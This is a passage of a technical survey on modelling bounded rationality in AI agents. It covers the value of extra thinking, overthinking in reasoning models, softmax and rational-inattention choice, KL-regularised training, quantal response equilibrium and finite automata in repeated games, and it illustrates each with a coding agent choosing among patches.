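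This is a mistake, because after seeing the 5 the agent can inspect again. For another 3, the second inspection shows which of the remaining patches is the 10, raising the agent's earnings from 5 to 10. After seeing the 0, a second inspection would gain only 2.5, so the agent should guess. The best plan is therefore to inspect once, and to inspect again only after seeing the 5. This plan earns 10, 10 or 7.5, which averages 9.17, and needs 1.33 inspections on average, which cost 4. That leaves a net of 5.17, so the first inspection has a value of 0.17 rather than −0.5.

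The shortcut loses very little utility here, but it wrongly predicts that the agent never inspects, when in fact it always does. Hay and colleagues explain that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the rule favours thinking, so does the best plan.

The best plan depends on the cost c of an inspection:

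| Cost per inspection | Best plan | Average inspections | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Inspect until it is clear which patch is worth 10 | 1.67 | 10 − 1.67c |
| 2.5 to 3.125 | Inspect once, and again only after seeing the 5 | 1.33 | 9.17 − 1.33c |
| Above 3.125 | Submit a patch at random | 0 | 5 |

The one-step rule gives the wrong answer only in the middle row. Outside that range a modeller can use it safely for this problem.

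Hay and colleagues also show that, under the best plan, the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. Perfect information would raise the agent's earnings from 5 to 10, so at a cost of 3 the limit is 5/3, or about 1.67 inspections, and the best plan stays below it. Individual runs can exceed the limit. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If the cost of simulating the second option is low enough, the agent should continue for as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. No fixed number of simulations guarantees a larger difference, so a very long deliberation does not prove that the stopping rule is bad.

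### Resource-rational analysis

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this calculation into a method for explaining behaviour called resource-rational analysis. The modeller specifies a task, the computations available to the agent and the resources each one uses, then derives the strategy that best balances decision quality against resource use and compares it with what the agent actually does. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes several applications to people. In one, Callaway and colleagues treat the feeling of knowing something that one can't quite recall as a useful signal that helps people keep searching their memory when success is likely and give up when it isn't.

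The table above is a small resource-rational analysis. It predicts that, at a cost of 3, an agent that finds the worthless patch guesses between the other two, while an agent that finds the mediocre patch keeps looking. Simon's satisficing agent, with an aspiration level of 4, instead accepts the mediocre patch, worth 5, and keeps looking if it finds the worthless one. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching what each does after its first inspection.

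The method can also make many strategies look optimal if the modeller chooses the list of computations and their penalties after seeing the behaviour. A fairer test is to estimate the penalties from one set of tasks and use them to predict behaviour on another.

### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Working out the best plan for the patches took more effort than inspecting all three. If this planning also counted against the agent, it would lead to the same regress as in Good's proposal. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) raises the same problem for Russell and Wefald's theory, since each level of reasoning would need another level above it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that calculating the exact value of a computation is also intractable in general.

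As with bounded optimality, the usual reply is that a designer can do the planning in advance. The agent can then apply the rule "inspect once, and again only after a 5" with almost no thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that even an imperfect rule can help, since the one-step rule, which tends to stop early, has beaten planners that ignore the cost of thinking.

Training can find a stopping rule as well. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a language model for each chain of thought z by the following amount:

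reward = log P(correct answer with z) − log P(correct answer without z) − γ · (tokens in z)

Suppose γ, the penalty per token, is 0.001. On a hard question, a chain of thought that raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80% gains log 4, or about 1.39, which justifies up to about 1,390 tokens. On an easy question, raising the chance from 90% to 99% gains only 0.095, which justifies up to about 95. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easier problems. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons at all.

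A learned rule answers the regress objection, but it is suited to the tasks and penalties for thinking used in training, and the agent may keep applying it after either has changed.

### Do reasoning models ration their thinking?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so its length gives a rough measure of how much they think. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked whether these models use tokens sensibly even without a reward for using fewer. Each of their 3,000 problems listed between 3 and 16 variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model had to find that pair among the possible pairs, which numbered from 3 to 120. It could test the pairs one by one, which takes little memory, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs each trial ruled out, which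 can be much quicker but requires keeping track of the remaining pairs.

The DeepSeek and Qwen3 models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, and eliminated pairs more often as the number grew. When the rule was that exactly one of the two variables had to be on, each trial typically eliminated fewer pairs, and the Qwen models rarely used elimination. DeepSeek-R1's output also got steadily longer as the number of variables and trials increased. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any explicit reward for saving computation.

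The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers never varied the penalty for thinking, and a model with no such penalty would also write more about 120 pairs than about 3. The change of strategy is better evidence, although the number of pairs and trials predicted it only weakly (the best statistical model had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value). Hu and colleagues mention that longer output may instead reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate results.

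In a study that MIT News reported in November 2025, de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues found that reasoning models use the most tokens on the problems that take people the most time. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the figures for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between tokens and human response times averaged 0.57 within each of seven tasks and reached 0.97 across them. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found further evidence of this match in three models, on problems that involve inferring an explanation.

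These correlations show that people and models both spend longer on harder problems, but not that either stops at the right time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' successful chains of thought were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. One interpretation is that people often give up when they stop expecting progress, while models carry on.

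Wang's data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models, and a stronger model may both succeed more often and write less. The pattern was also less clear on a task about relations between objects, where each model made only five to eight errors. Thinking at length may also have been reasonable even when the attempt failed, because an agent has to judge the value of thinking before it knows the result. As a direct test, Wang proposes running the same model repeatedly on the same problem with randomly chosen token budgets and measuring whether accuracy rises with the budget.

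Hu and Wang varied the effort setting for two of OpenAI's open models on six tasks. The setting had little effect on how the models divided their tokens between problems, and the correlation between token use and human times across tasks stayed at about 0.89. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount at every setting. Hu and Wang infer that the setting imposes a maximum, while training fixed how the models allocate their thinking. A learned stopping rule would behave this way if it ignored the current charge for thinking. But the finding may not extend to other models, since GPT-5's costs rose steeply with effort in the nudging experiment.

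### Thinking too long

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. A typical easy question asked for the length in centimetres of a steel rod one metre long. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 154 thinking tokens on the easy questions, and Mistral's Magistral Small used 3,303. The largest Qwen3 model got 96.9% of the easy questions right with thinking turned off and 98.3% with it on, when it used 1,632 tokens per question. On the hard questions, thinking raised the same model's accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5% and used about 10,600 more tokens. Thinking therefore added roughly 0.9 percentage points of accuracy per thousand tokens on the easy questions and 3.5 on the hard ones.

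Aggarwal and colleagues chose the hard tasks because a small thinking model did better on them than this same Qwen model did without thinking, so the large gain there is partly due to this selection. The token counts on the easy questions are more informative. An agent that paid any appreciable price per token would not use 1,632 tokens on a question it almost always gets right without thinking. A simple explanation is that the customer pays for the tokens. If training rewards only correct answers, their price is not part of the model's objective.

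Easy questions also continue to require a lot of computation because a deployed model usually doesn't learn from answering them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that models needed more thinking tokens when they had more letters to count, and needed them again on every trial. Frequent practice did not reduce the number of tokens needed, because thinking leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Measuring how much thinking is wasted requires knowing what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took six open models' chains of thought on mathematics, science and programming questions, cut them at many points, and generated 16 answers from each point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and by the end of the chain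 accuracy had fallen 9.03 percentage points. The loss in accuracy varied by subject. On one set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on graduate-level science questions 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17 points.

Thinking was still worthwhile overall, raising the models' average accuracy from 36% with no thinking to 72% at the end of the full chain. But an ideal stopping rule, based on advance knowledge of where each chain would peak, could have matched that accuracy with 14.2% of the tokens. A rule that set one limit per question for all attempts would have needed 35%.

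These figures overstate what a real stopping rule could save, because the point where an agent's accuracy will peak isn't known in advance, and because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually higher than the true peak. When Guan and colleagues checked the effect of this noise by using 4 answers per cut instead of 16, the measured loss rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points, so with more than 16 it would probably fall below 9.03.

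Agents can achieve some of the saving without hindsight, however. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a rule that decides during the reasoning whether the agent should stop and act. An agent based on a Qwen model used far fewer tokens than with full thinking and succeeded about as often. One based on a Nemotron model also used fewer tokens and succeeded more often.

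### What a price on thinking leaves out

The Nemotron result is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the agent is charged for thinking, extra thinking can waste tokens but cannot make its decision worse on average, because it can always ignore what it has worked out and do what it would have done anyway. The theory can explain why a model thinks for too long about a steel rod by setting the charge to zero, but no charge explains why the model would reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one.

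Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied the thinking that models do after first reaching the correct answer. They call this extra thinking "verbose" if the model keeps the correct answer and "harmful" if it doesn't. For models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Ordinary early-stopping methods cut verbose thinking by up to half but did little to reduce harmful thinking.

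Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. They use this to answer the possible objection that some of these "lost" answers were only luck, since a model guessing at random will reach the right answer sooner or later. Lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions. Guan and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem is real but limited. Most late steps left accuracy unchanged, but in some late stretches more steps lowered it than raised it. To reproduce this, a model of the agent needs to include a chance of error in each step of thought as well as a penalty for taking it.

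Thinking too little is harder to detect because it can happen within a long chain of thought. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue Wang and colleagues, in which incorrect answers to challenging problems used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The models seemed to abandon promising approaches too early and start new ones, thinking too much overall but too little about each approach. A higher penalty per token would shorten the chain without giving the model any reason to stay with a good idea.

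## Noisy choice and costly information

A price on thinking affects when an agent stops, but once the agent knows what the three patches are worth, it still submits patch A every time. A deployed coding agent might submit patch A on seven runs out of ten, patch B on two and patch C on one. The usual model of this scatter is softmax choice, in which the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a noise parameter λ:

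P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ)

The sum runs over all the options b. With λ = 1, the agent picks patch A about 99.3% of the time. With λ = 5, the probabilities are about 0.67 for patch A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C, and expected utility falls to 7.88. The agent's choices approach those of the idealised agent as λ shrinks towards 0, and become closer to random as λ grows.

The noise parameter λ has the same units as utility, so multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that a noise parameter fitted to a language model's choices therefore depends on the units of the payoffs.

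### Utility plus random shocks

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the agent misjudges each patch slightly, adding a random shock to its utility, and submits the patch with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow an extreme value distribution with scale λ, so the total for patch a falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − U(a))/λ)). The probability that patch a has the highest total is the density of its total at x times the probability that every other total falls below x, integrated over x. The exponents add, and the integral equals the softmax formula.

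The derivation depends on how the shocks are distributed. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) cites proofs by Daniel McFadden and John Yellott that only extreme value shocks lead to softmax, and adds that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should have this distribution. Normally distributed shocks, which Mazeika and colleagues used for pairs of outcomes, are at least as natural but give no simple formula for three or more options, so a large part of softmax's appeal is convenience.

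### A price on leaving the default

The other derivation needs no shocks. Suppose the agent has a default policy p0, which describes what it would do without examining the task, and that moving away from the default takes effort. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the agent's policy p has moved:

D(p‖p0) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / p0(a) )

It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If each nat costs λ, the agent should choose the p that maximises

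Σ p(a) · U(a) − λ · D(p‖p0)

The best policy is

p\*(a) = p0(a) · exp(U(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(b) · exp(U(b)/λ)

This is because the objective becomes λ · log Z − λ · D(p‖p\*) when we solve this equation for U(a) and substitute the result. Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = p\*. The highest achievable value, net of the information cost, is therefore λ · log Z. With a uniform default, p\* is ordinary softmax choice.

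For the three patches at λ = 5, with a uniform default, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected utility | Divergence in nats | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Softmax | 7.876 | 0.266 | 1.331 | 6.545 |
| Always choose patch A | 10 | 1.099 | 5.493 | 4.507 |

With this penalty on information, always finding the best patch is worse than guessing. Occasionally choosing patch C is part of the best policy here, whereas in the derivation from shocks it is a mistake.

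The default can also represent a bias. If the agent's default gives patch B a 60% probability because it comes first in the list, and the others 20% each, then at λ = 5 the agent picks patch B 49% of the time and patch A 45%. At λ = 1 it picks patch A 98% of the time, because the difference in utility outweighs the bias.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses three conditions to justify a logarithmic cost for narrowing down possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of what remains, it rises as that probability falls, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. The paper compares this to pushing a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box, where the work needed grows with the logarithm of the compression. A coding agent's costs may not behave this way, since a test suite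 takes as long to run when it rules out one patch in a hundred as when it rules out ninety-nine.

The theory describes real effort for at least one procedure. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that draws an option from its default policy, accepts it with probability exp((U − U_max)/λ), where U_max is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects the option. At λ = 5, this agent always accepts patch A, accepts patch B 37% of the time and accepts patch C 14% of the time. Its final choices follow the softmax probabilities exactly, and it makes about two draws on average, compared with about three at λ = 1. These averages would be the same with three million patches in the same proportions, whereas the idealised agent would have to compare all three million. However, the agent must know U_max before it starts.

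### Choosing what to learn

So far the default has been given in advance. In the theory of rational inattention, the agent works out the best default by deciding what is worth knowing. In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) proposed that what a person observes can affect their actions only through a channel of finite capacity, like a telephone line that carries a limited number of bits per second. He used the idea to explain why economic behaviour is slow to respond to news.

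Matějka and McKay applied it to choices from a list. Their agent starts with beliefs about what each option might be worth, and can ask any question about the options before choosing. The cost of an answer is λ times the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions needed. The agent then chooses option i with probability

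P(i | v) = P⁰(i) · exp(v_i/λ) / Σ P⁰(j) · exp(v_j/λ)

where v lists the true values and P⁰(i) is how often the agent picks option i on average over everything that might be true. This is the same formula as before, with the default replaced by the agent's own average behaviour.

If the agent knows the three values but not which patch has which, the patches are interchangeable and P⁰ is uniform. At λ = 5 the agent chooses with the same probabilities as before. It acquires 0.266 nats of information, about a quarter of the 1.099 it would need to identify patch A for certain. Here the agent can acquire partial information, whereas in the previous section it could only make whole inspections.

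When options differ from the start, the agent may ignore some of them. Matějka and McKay describe a commuter choosing between a train that is certainly worth 0.5 and two buses, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the commuter knows that exactly one bus is fast, they never take the train and use all their attention to tell the buses apart. Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which cannot happen in any model based on random shocks. An agent that always picks a safe option without looking may start to investigate when a new option offers a large gain or a large loss, and sometimes discovers that another option it had neglected is the best one.

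Rational inattention is not flexible enough to explain Buchanan and Foster's finding that adding a plainly worse third portfolio changed the relative odds of choosing the other two. A rationally inattentive agent that knows from the start that an option is worse in every case never picks it, and chooses among the remaining options as if it weren't there.

Using the formula also requires finding P⁰, which is most of the work. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, notes that P⁰ usually has no closed form and may not be unique, though algorithms can approach it step by step. The choice probabilities alone don't show whether costly information caused them. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that, for one given set of starting beliefs, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any model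 that adds random shocks to utility.

For language-model agents, the theory is perhaps most useful for deciding when to ask a question. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass tasks to one another in plain language, where the rate of misunderstanding varied 4-fold to 13-fold across receivers. Before sending a message, an agent could query the receiver to learn what kind of model it was. Yang and colleagues prove that the value of a query has an upper limit, which rises with the information the query yields, with diminishing returns. Even a query that identifies the receiver perfectly has no value if the sender would write the same message anyway. In their experiment, querying in 18.2% of episodes lowered misunderstandings only from 3.84% to 3.79%. Rewriting the message helped far more, mostly through changes that made it clearer to every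 receiver.

### Sequences of actions

For a task with many steps, the information cost enters the Bellman equation. The maximum over actions becomes a smoother average that gives extra weight to good actions:

V(s) = λ · log Σ p0(a | s) · exp( [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)] / λ )

The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. In each state, the agent picks action a with probability proportional to p0(a | s) times the exponential term. As λ approaches 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

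An agent that follows this equation accounts for its own future information costs. Suppose the coding agent must first open one of two files. The first contains our three patches, and the second contains a single patch worth 7. Ignoring discounting, the idealised agent opens the first file and gets 10. At λ = 5, the first file is worth 6.545 because choosing well among its three patches has an information cost. The agent therefore slightly prefers the second file, where it has no choice to make, and opens it 52% of the time.

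λ can vary from step to step. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) assigns a separate resource parameter to each node in a decision tree, including nodes where chance or another party moves. In one limit, the other party acts as a perfect adversary and the equation becomes the minimax rule from game theory.

### Several noisy players

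When several agents choose at once, each one's expected utilities depend on how the others behave. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995 for this situation. Every player uses softmax choice and calculates the expected utility of each action given the other players' actual, noisy behaviour. As the noise disappears, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

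A variant of matching pennies shows the effect of the noise. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns k for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 1 in the first two cases and 2 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because that keeps Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column plays Left with probability 1/k, so less often as k grows. Yet when Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a version of the game with a prize equivalent to k = 8, 96% of Row players chose Top.

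Quantal response equilibrium predicts a shift in this direction. With k = 8 and λ = 1 for both players, Row plays Top 84% of the time and Column plays Left about a third of the time. The larger prize attracts Row to Top, and Column's choices are too noisy to fully offset this. But no shared value of λ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time, so matching the human result requires a separate λ for each player.

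In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) gave this game to six language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With reasoning on, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8, much like the human subjects. The individual replies mostly do not look like noisy choice, although the totals do. For 65 of the 72 versions of Row's prompt at k = 4 and k = 8, Google's Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies. At k = 2, where the two actions are equally attractive if Column is equally likely to play either, it chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. It chose Top 50% of the time at k = 2 only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

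A small λ combined with a default that strongly favours the first item would reproduce both results, but plain softmax would not, because it predicts a mixture within each version of the prompt. The difference matters in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. Foster also asked the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, and none did so reliably without a tool that supplied random numbers.

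Quantal response has a better record with people. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) tested it on games in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Adding it to a model of limited strategic reasoning substantially improved the fit in every class of game. Quantal response is also convenient in theoretical work on AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses it to model a person who consults several AI systems, and proves a bound on the utility the person loses compared with a perfect response. With n options and a uniform default, the formulas above give such a bound, λ · log n. For three patches at λ = 1, the bound is 1.10 and the actual loss is 0.03.

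### The same formula in training

Softmax choice with a default also appears in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward r without straying too far from the original model π0. The objective is

expected reward − β · D(π‖π0)

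where π is the model in training and β is the price of straying. This is the objective from the second derivation with new letters, so it has the same solution, π\*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where x is a complete text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as an update on evidence, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the text with the highest reward, over and over. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run.

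Suppose the original model writes our three patches equally often, the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and β = 5. A perfectly trained model then submits them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An observer who saw only these frequencies might conclude that information is costly for the model and that it therefore gathers less of it.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the penalty applies only during training, when the developer's software computes it and uses it to adjust the weights. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the model incurs no penalty for departing from π0. Writing patch A takes as much computation as writing a patch of the same length that the original model would have preferred. The rejection procedure described earlier produces the same frequencies from the original model, but it uses extra computation at run time because it makes about two draws for every patch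 it submits.

The two kinds of agent should respond differently when the stakes rise. In Matějka and McKay's model, an agent for which information is costly gathers more of it when more depends on the choice, and so makes fewer mistakes. A trained model has no such reason to change, unless training also taught it to take more care over important tasks. In Foster's experiment, multiplying all the prizes by ten changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. One would expect this if the models were not weighing a fixed information cost against the prize, but the prizes were imaginary and may not have worked as incentives.

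Training also may not reach the formula's solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian interpretation holds as training converges, and that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula describes the target of training, so a modeller who uses it for a deployed agent should check it against the agent's behaviour.

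### Where softmax goes wrong

Some of softmax's failures come from its mathematics and would remain even with a perfectly fitted λ. The best known is that duplicating an option makes the other options less likely to be chosen. If a second copy of patch B appears under another file name, then at λ = 5 the chance of choosing patch A falls from 67% to 53%, while the combined chance of choosing either copy of B rises from 24% to 39%. With ten copies of B, the chance of choosing patch A falls to 21%. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. It later became known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour should not draw passengers away from the train.

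Adjusting the default policy can fix this. If the two copies of patch B split the one-third default probability that the single patch had, the original odds return. Ortega and colleagues show that this works for options split into any number of parts. Rational inattention gives the same result without any adjustment, because an agent that knows two options are identical treats them as one. In both cases, the modeller or the agent has to recognise the duplicates, which is hard when the options are texts, since a language model can word the same answer in thousands of ways.

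Softmax also makes large mistakes extremely rare, provided the agent knows what each option does. Suppose a fourth option deletes the customer's database and is worth −100. At λ = 5, the agent chooses it on about 2 in 10 billion runs. Now suppose that on 1% of runs the agent mistakes the real database for a disposable copy and believes that deleting it is as good as submitting patch A. It then deletes the database on about 0.4% of all runs, roughly 20 million times as often. Anyone estimating the risk of a disaster therefore has to model false beliefs separately.

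Finally, the standard model treats errors as independent, so a developer who relies on it might overestimate how well copies of an agent can check one another's work. At λ = 5, three independent copies of the coding agent would all choose patch C only 0.07% of the time, but the figure could be as high as 9% if they share a weakness that makes them choose patch C on the same tasks. Copies of one model have the same weights and often see nearly the same prompt, and Foster's results show how a shared habit, such as choosing the first item, can make them agree.

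Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop the assumption that players in a game choose independently. They imagine a mediator who recommends an action to each player, and they allow players to follow a recommendation even if another action would be slightly better. Their model predicts the most random joint pattern of play that keeps these losses within set limits. They tested it on 201,600 decisions by six versions of GPT-5 and on earlier data from people. It fitted the human games much better than ordinary quantal response did, and it also fitted games between AI models better overall. Part of this advantage comes from flexibility, since the model has four adjustable limits in a game with two players and two actions each, while three numbers are enough to describe any joint pattern of play in that game. Ordinary quantal response still did better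 in human-AI games that the researchers had constructed to make the players' choices independent.

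## Limits on memory and on what the agent can work out

An agent that follows the softmax formula makes random mistakes, but it still remembers everything it has seen and knows everything that follows from it. A coding agent, by contrast, may lose track of which patches it has already tried, and it can read a whole patch without working out that the patch will crash. Perfect memory is the easier of the two assumptions to remove.

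### Machines with a fixed number of states

The simplest model of limited memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and the other player's last action. A machine with nine states can therefore tell apart at most nine situations.

Suppose two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly ten rounds. In each round, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Ideal players defect in round 10 because there is no later round in which the other could punish them. Nothing they do in round 9 can then affect round 10, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each earns 10 in total, but would have earned 30 if both had cooperated in every round.

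Now let one player be a machine with two states, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The partner has these options, among others:

| Partner's plan | Partner's total | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Cooperate in every round | 30 | 1 |
| Cooperate for eight rounds, then defect | 29 | 9 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 31 | 10 |

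The partner needs ten states to defect for the first time in round 10, because it has to tell that round apart from nine earlier ones that all looked the same. A partner with nine states or fewer does best by cooperating throughout. Two of these two-state machines are therefore in equilibrium, and each earns 30. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition that each machine has at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds.

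Neyman's original paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), allows much larger machines. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact bounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If 1,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply with k = 3, the machines can have between 10 and a billion states, and in that equilibrium each player averages at least 2.67 per round, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

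*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) attributes the cooperation to players who cannot count to the last round and so in effect treat the game as endless. This explanation fits the ten-round example but not the large machines, since one with a billion states can easily count to 1,000. In the large-machine equilibria, the players follow a joint pattern of moves so complicated that following it uses all their states, leaving none for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this as "exhausting" the machine and objects that the pattern collapses when there is noise. Noise is hard to avoid in a long game; if each player misreads its record in 1% of rounds, only 13% of 100-round games pass without a mistake. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) adds that strategies this complex do not satisfactorily explain why people cooperate.

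The ideal prediction returns if the machines are large enough. Neyman shows that once the number of states in both machines is exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players, so both defect throughout. One state for every possible sequence of the partner's moves is certainly enough, which for 100 rounds means about 10³⁰ states. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a more general theorem, under which cooperation can survive even if only one of the two machines is below the exponential threshold.

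A similar threshold applies when the players' interests are opposed. In matching pennies, a player with n states can draw a random sequence of n moves before the game and keep repeating it. Ben-Porath proved that in a long game an opponent gains almost nothing from a larger machine unless its size is exponential in n. With 20 states, there are about a million possible sequences, and the opponent needs roughly that many states to identify the one being played. The idealised prediction therefore remains accurate even when one player has much more memory than the other. But a language-model agent would need a tool to draw the sequence, because none of the models in Foster's experiments could randomise reliably without one.

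### Context windows and notes

A language-model agent that sees only the last m rounds of a game has what game theorists call bounded recall. It is equivalent to an automaton with one state for each possible sequence of outcomes over m rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means 4^m states, or 1,024 for a recall of five rounds.

An agent that recalls only the last five rounds can do less than its 1,024 states suggest. An ordinary automaton with that many states could count to ten, but this agent cannot. If both players have always cooperated, it sees the same five cooperative rounds in round 7 as in round 10, so it cannot save its first defection for the end. Modelling a context window as an ordinary automaton with the same number of states would therefore overstate what the agent can do.

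Notes remove the memory limit almost completely. Writing down the round number takes 4 bits in a ten-round game and 7 bits in a 100-round game. A full log of the partner's moves over 100 rounds takes 100 bits, or 13 bytes. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different logs, enough for a separate state for every history. Two agents with such logs have all the memory they need to defect throughout, as ideal players do. To predict whether two agents will cooperate in a game of known length, a modeller should first find out what each agent's scaffold records.

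An automaton always has direct access to its current state, whereas a language model has to find the relevant line in its context and use it correctly. Poor retrieval may be one reason GPT-6 Astra became less reliable when Zhao and colleagues gave it a whole chain of problems at once. More storage would not have helped, because all the problems were already in its context. Giving the model a well-timed reminder, as in the earlier test for forgetting, would show how much of the failure is due to retrieval.

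A model can also charge the agent for memory instead of capping it. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) subtracts charges for observation, action, computation and memory from the agent's reward. In the ten-round game, counting to round 10 raises the total from 30 to 31 but takes eight more states than the two-state machine has, so a charge above 0.125 per state makes counting unprofitable. However, any positive charge on states also destroys a cooperative equilibrium that a cap supports. The state that punishes defection is never used while both players cooperate, so each player can avoid the charge for it by dropping it. Once one player has done so, the other can defect in every round and earn 40. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* argues that a model that charges for computation can still explain cooperation, but the result depends on which operations carry a charge.

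### AIXI and its time-bounded version

Limiting an agent's memory does not remove logical omniscience from the model, because the automaton's designer may have put unlimited effort into choosing its states. Finding the best small machine for a task can itself be a hard problem. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, shows how demanding the assumption of logical omniscience is, even for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

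AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives shorter programs more weight. It follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q)

where the sum runs over all programs q that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the world. Suppose that a test has passed ten times, and that only two programs fit this record. A 10-bit program makes the test pass forever, and a 16-bit program makes it fail on the eleventh run. The first has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the second, so AIXI gives a failure on the next run a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%.

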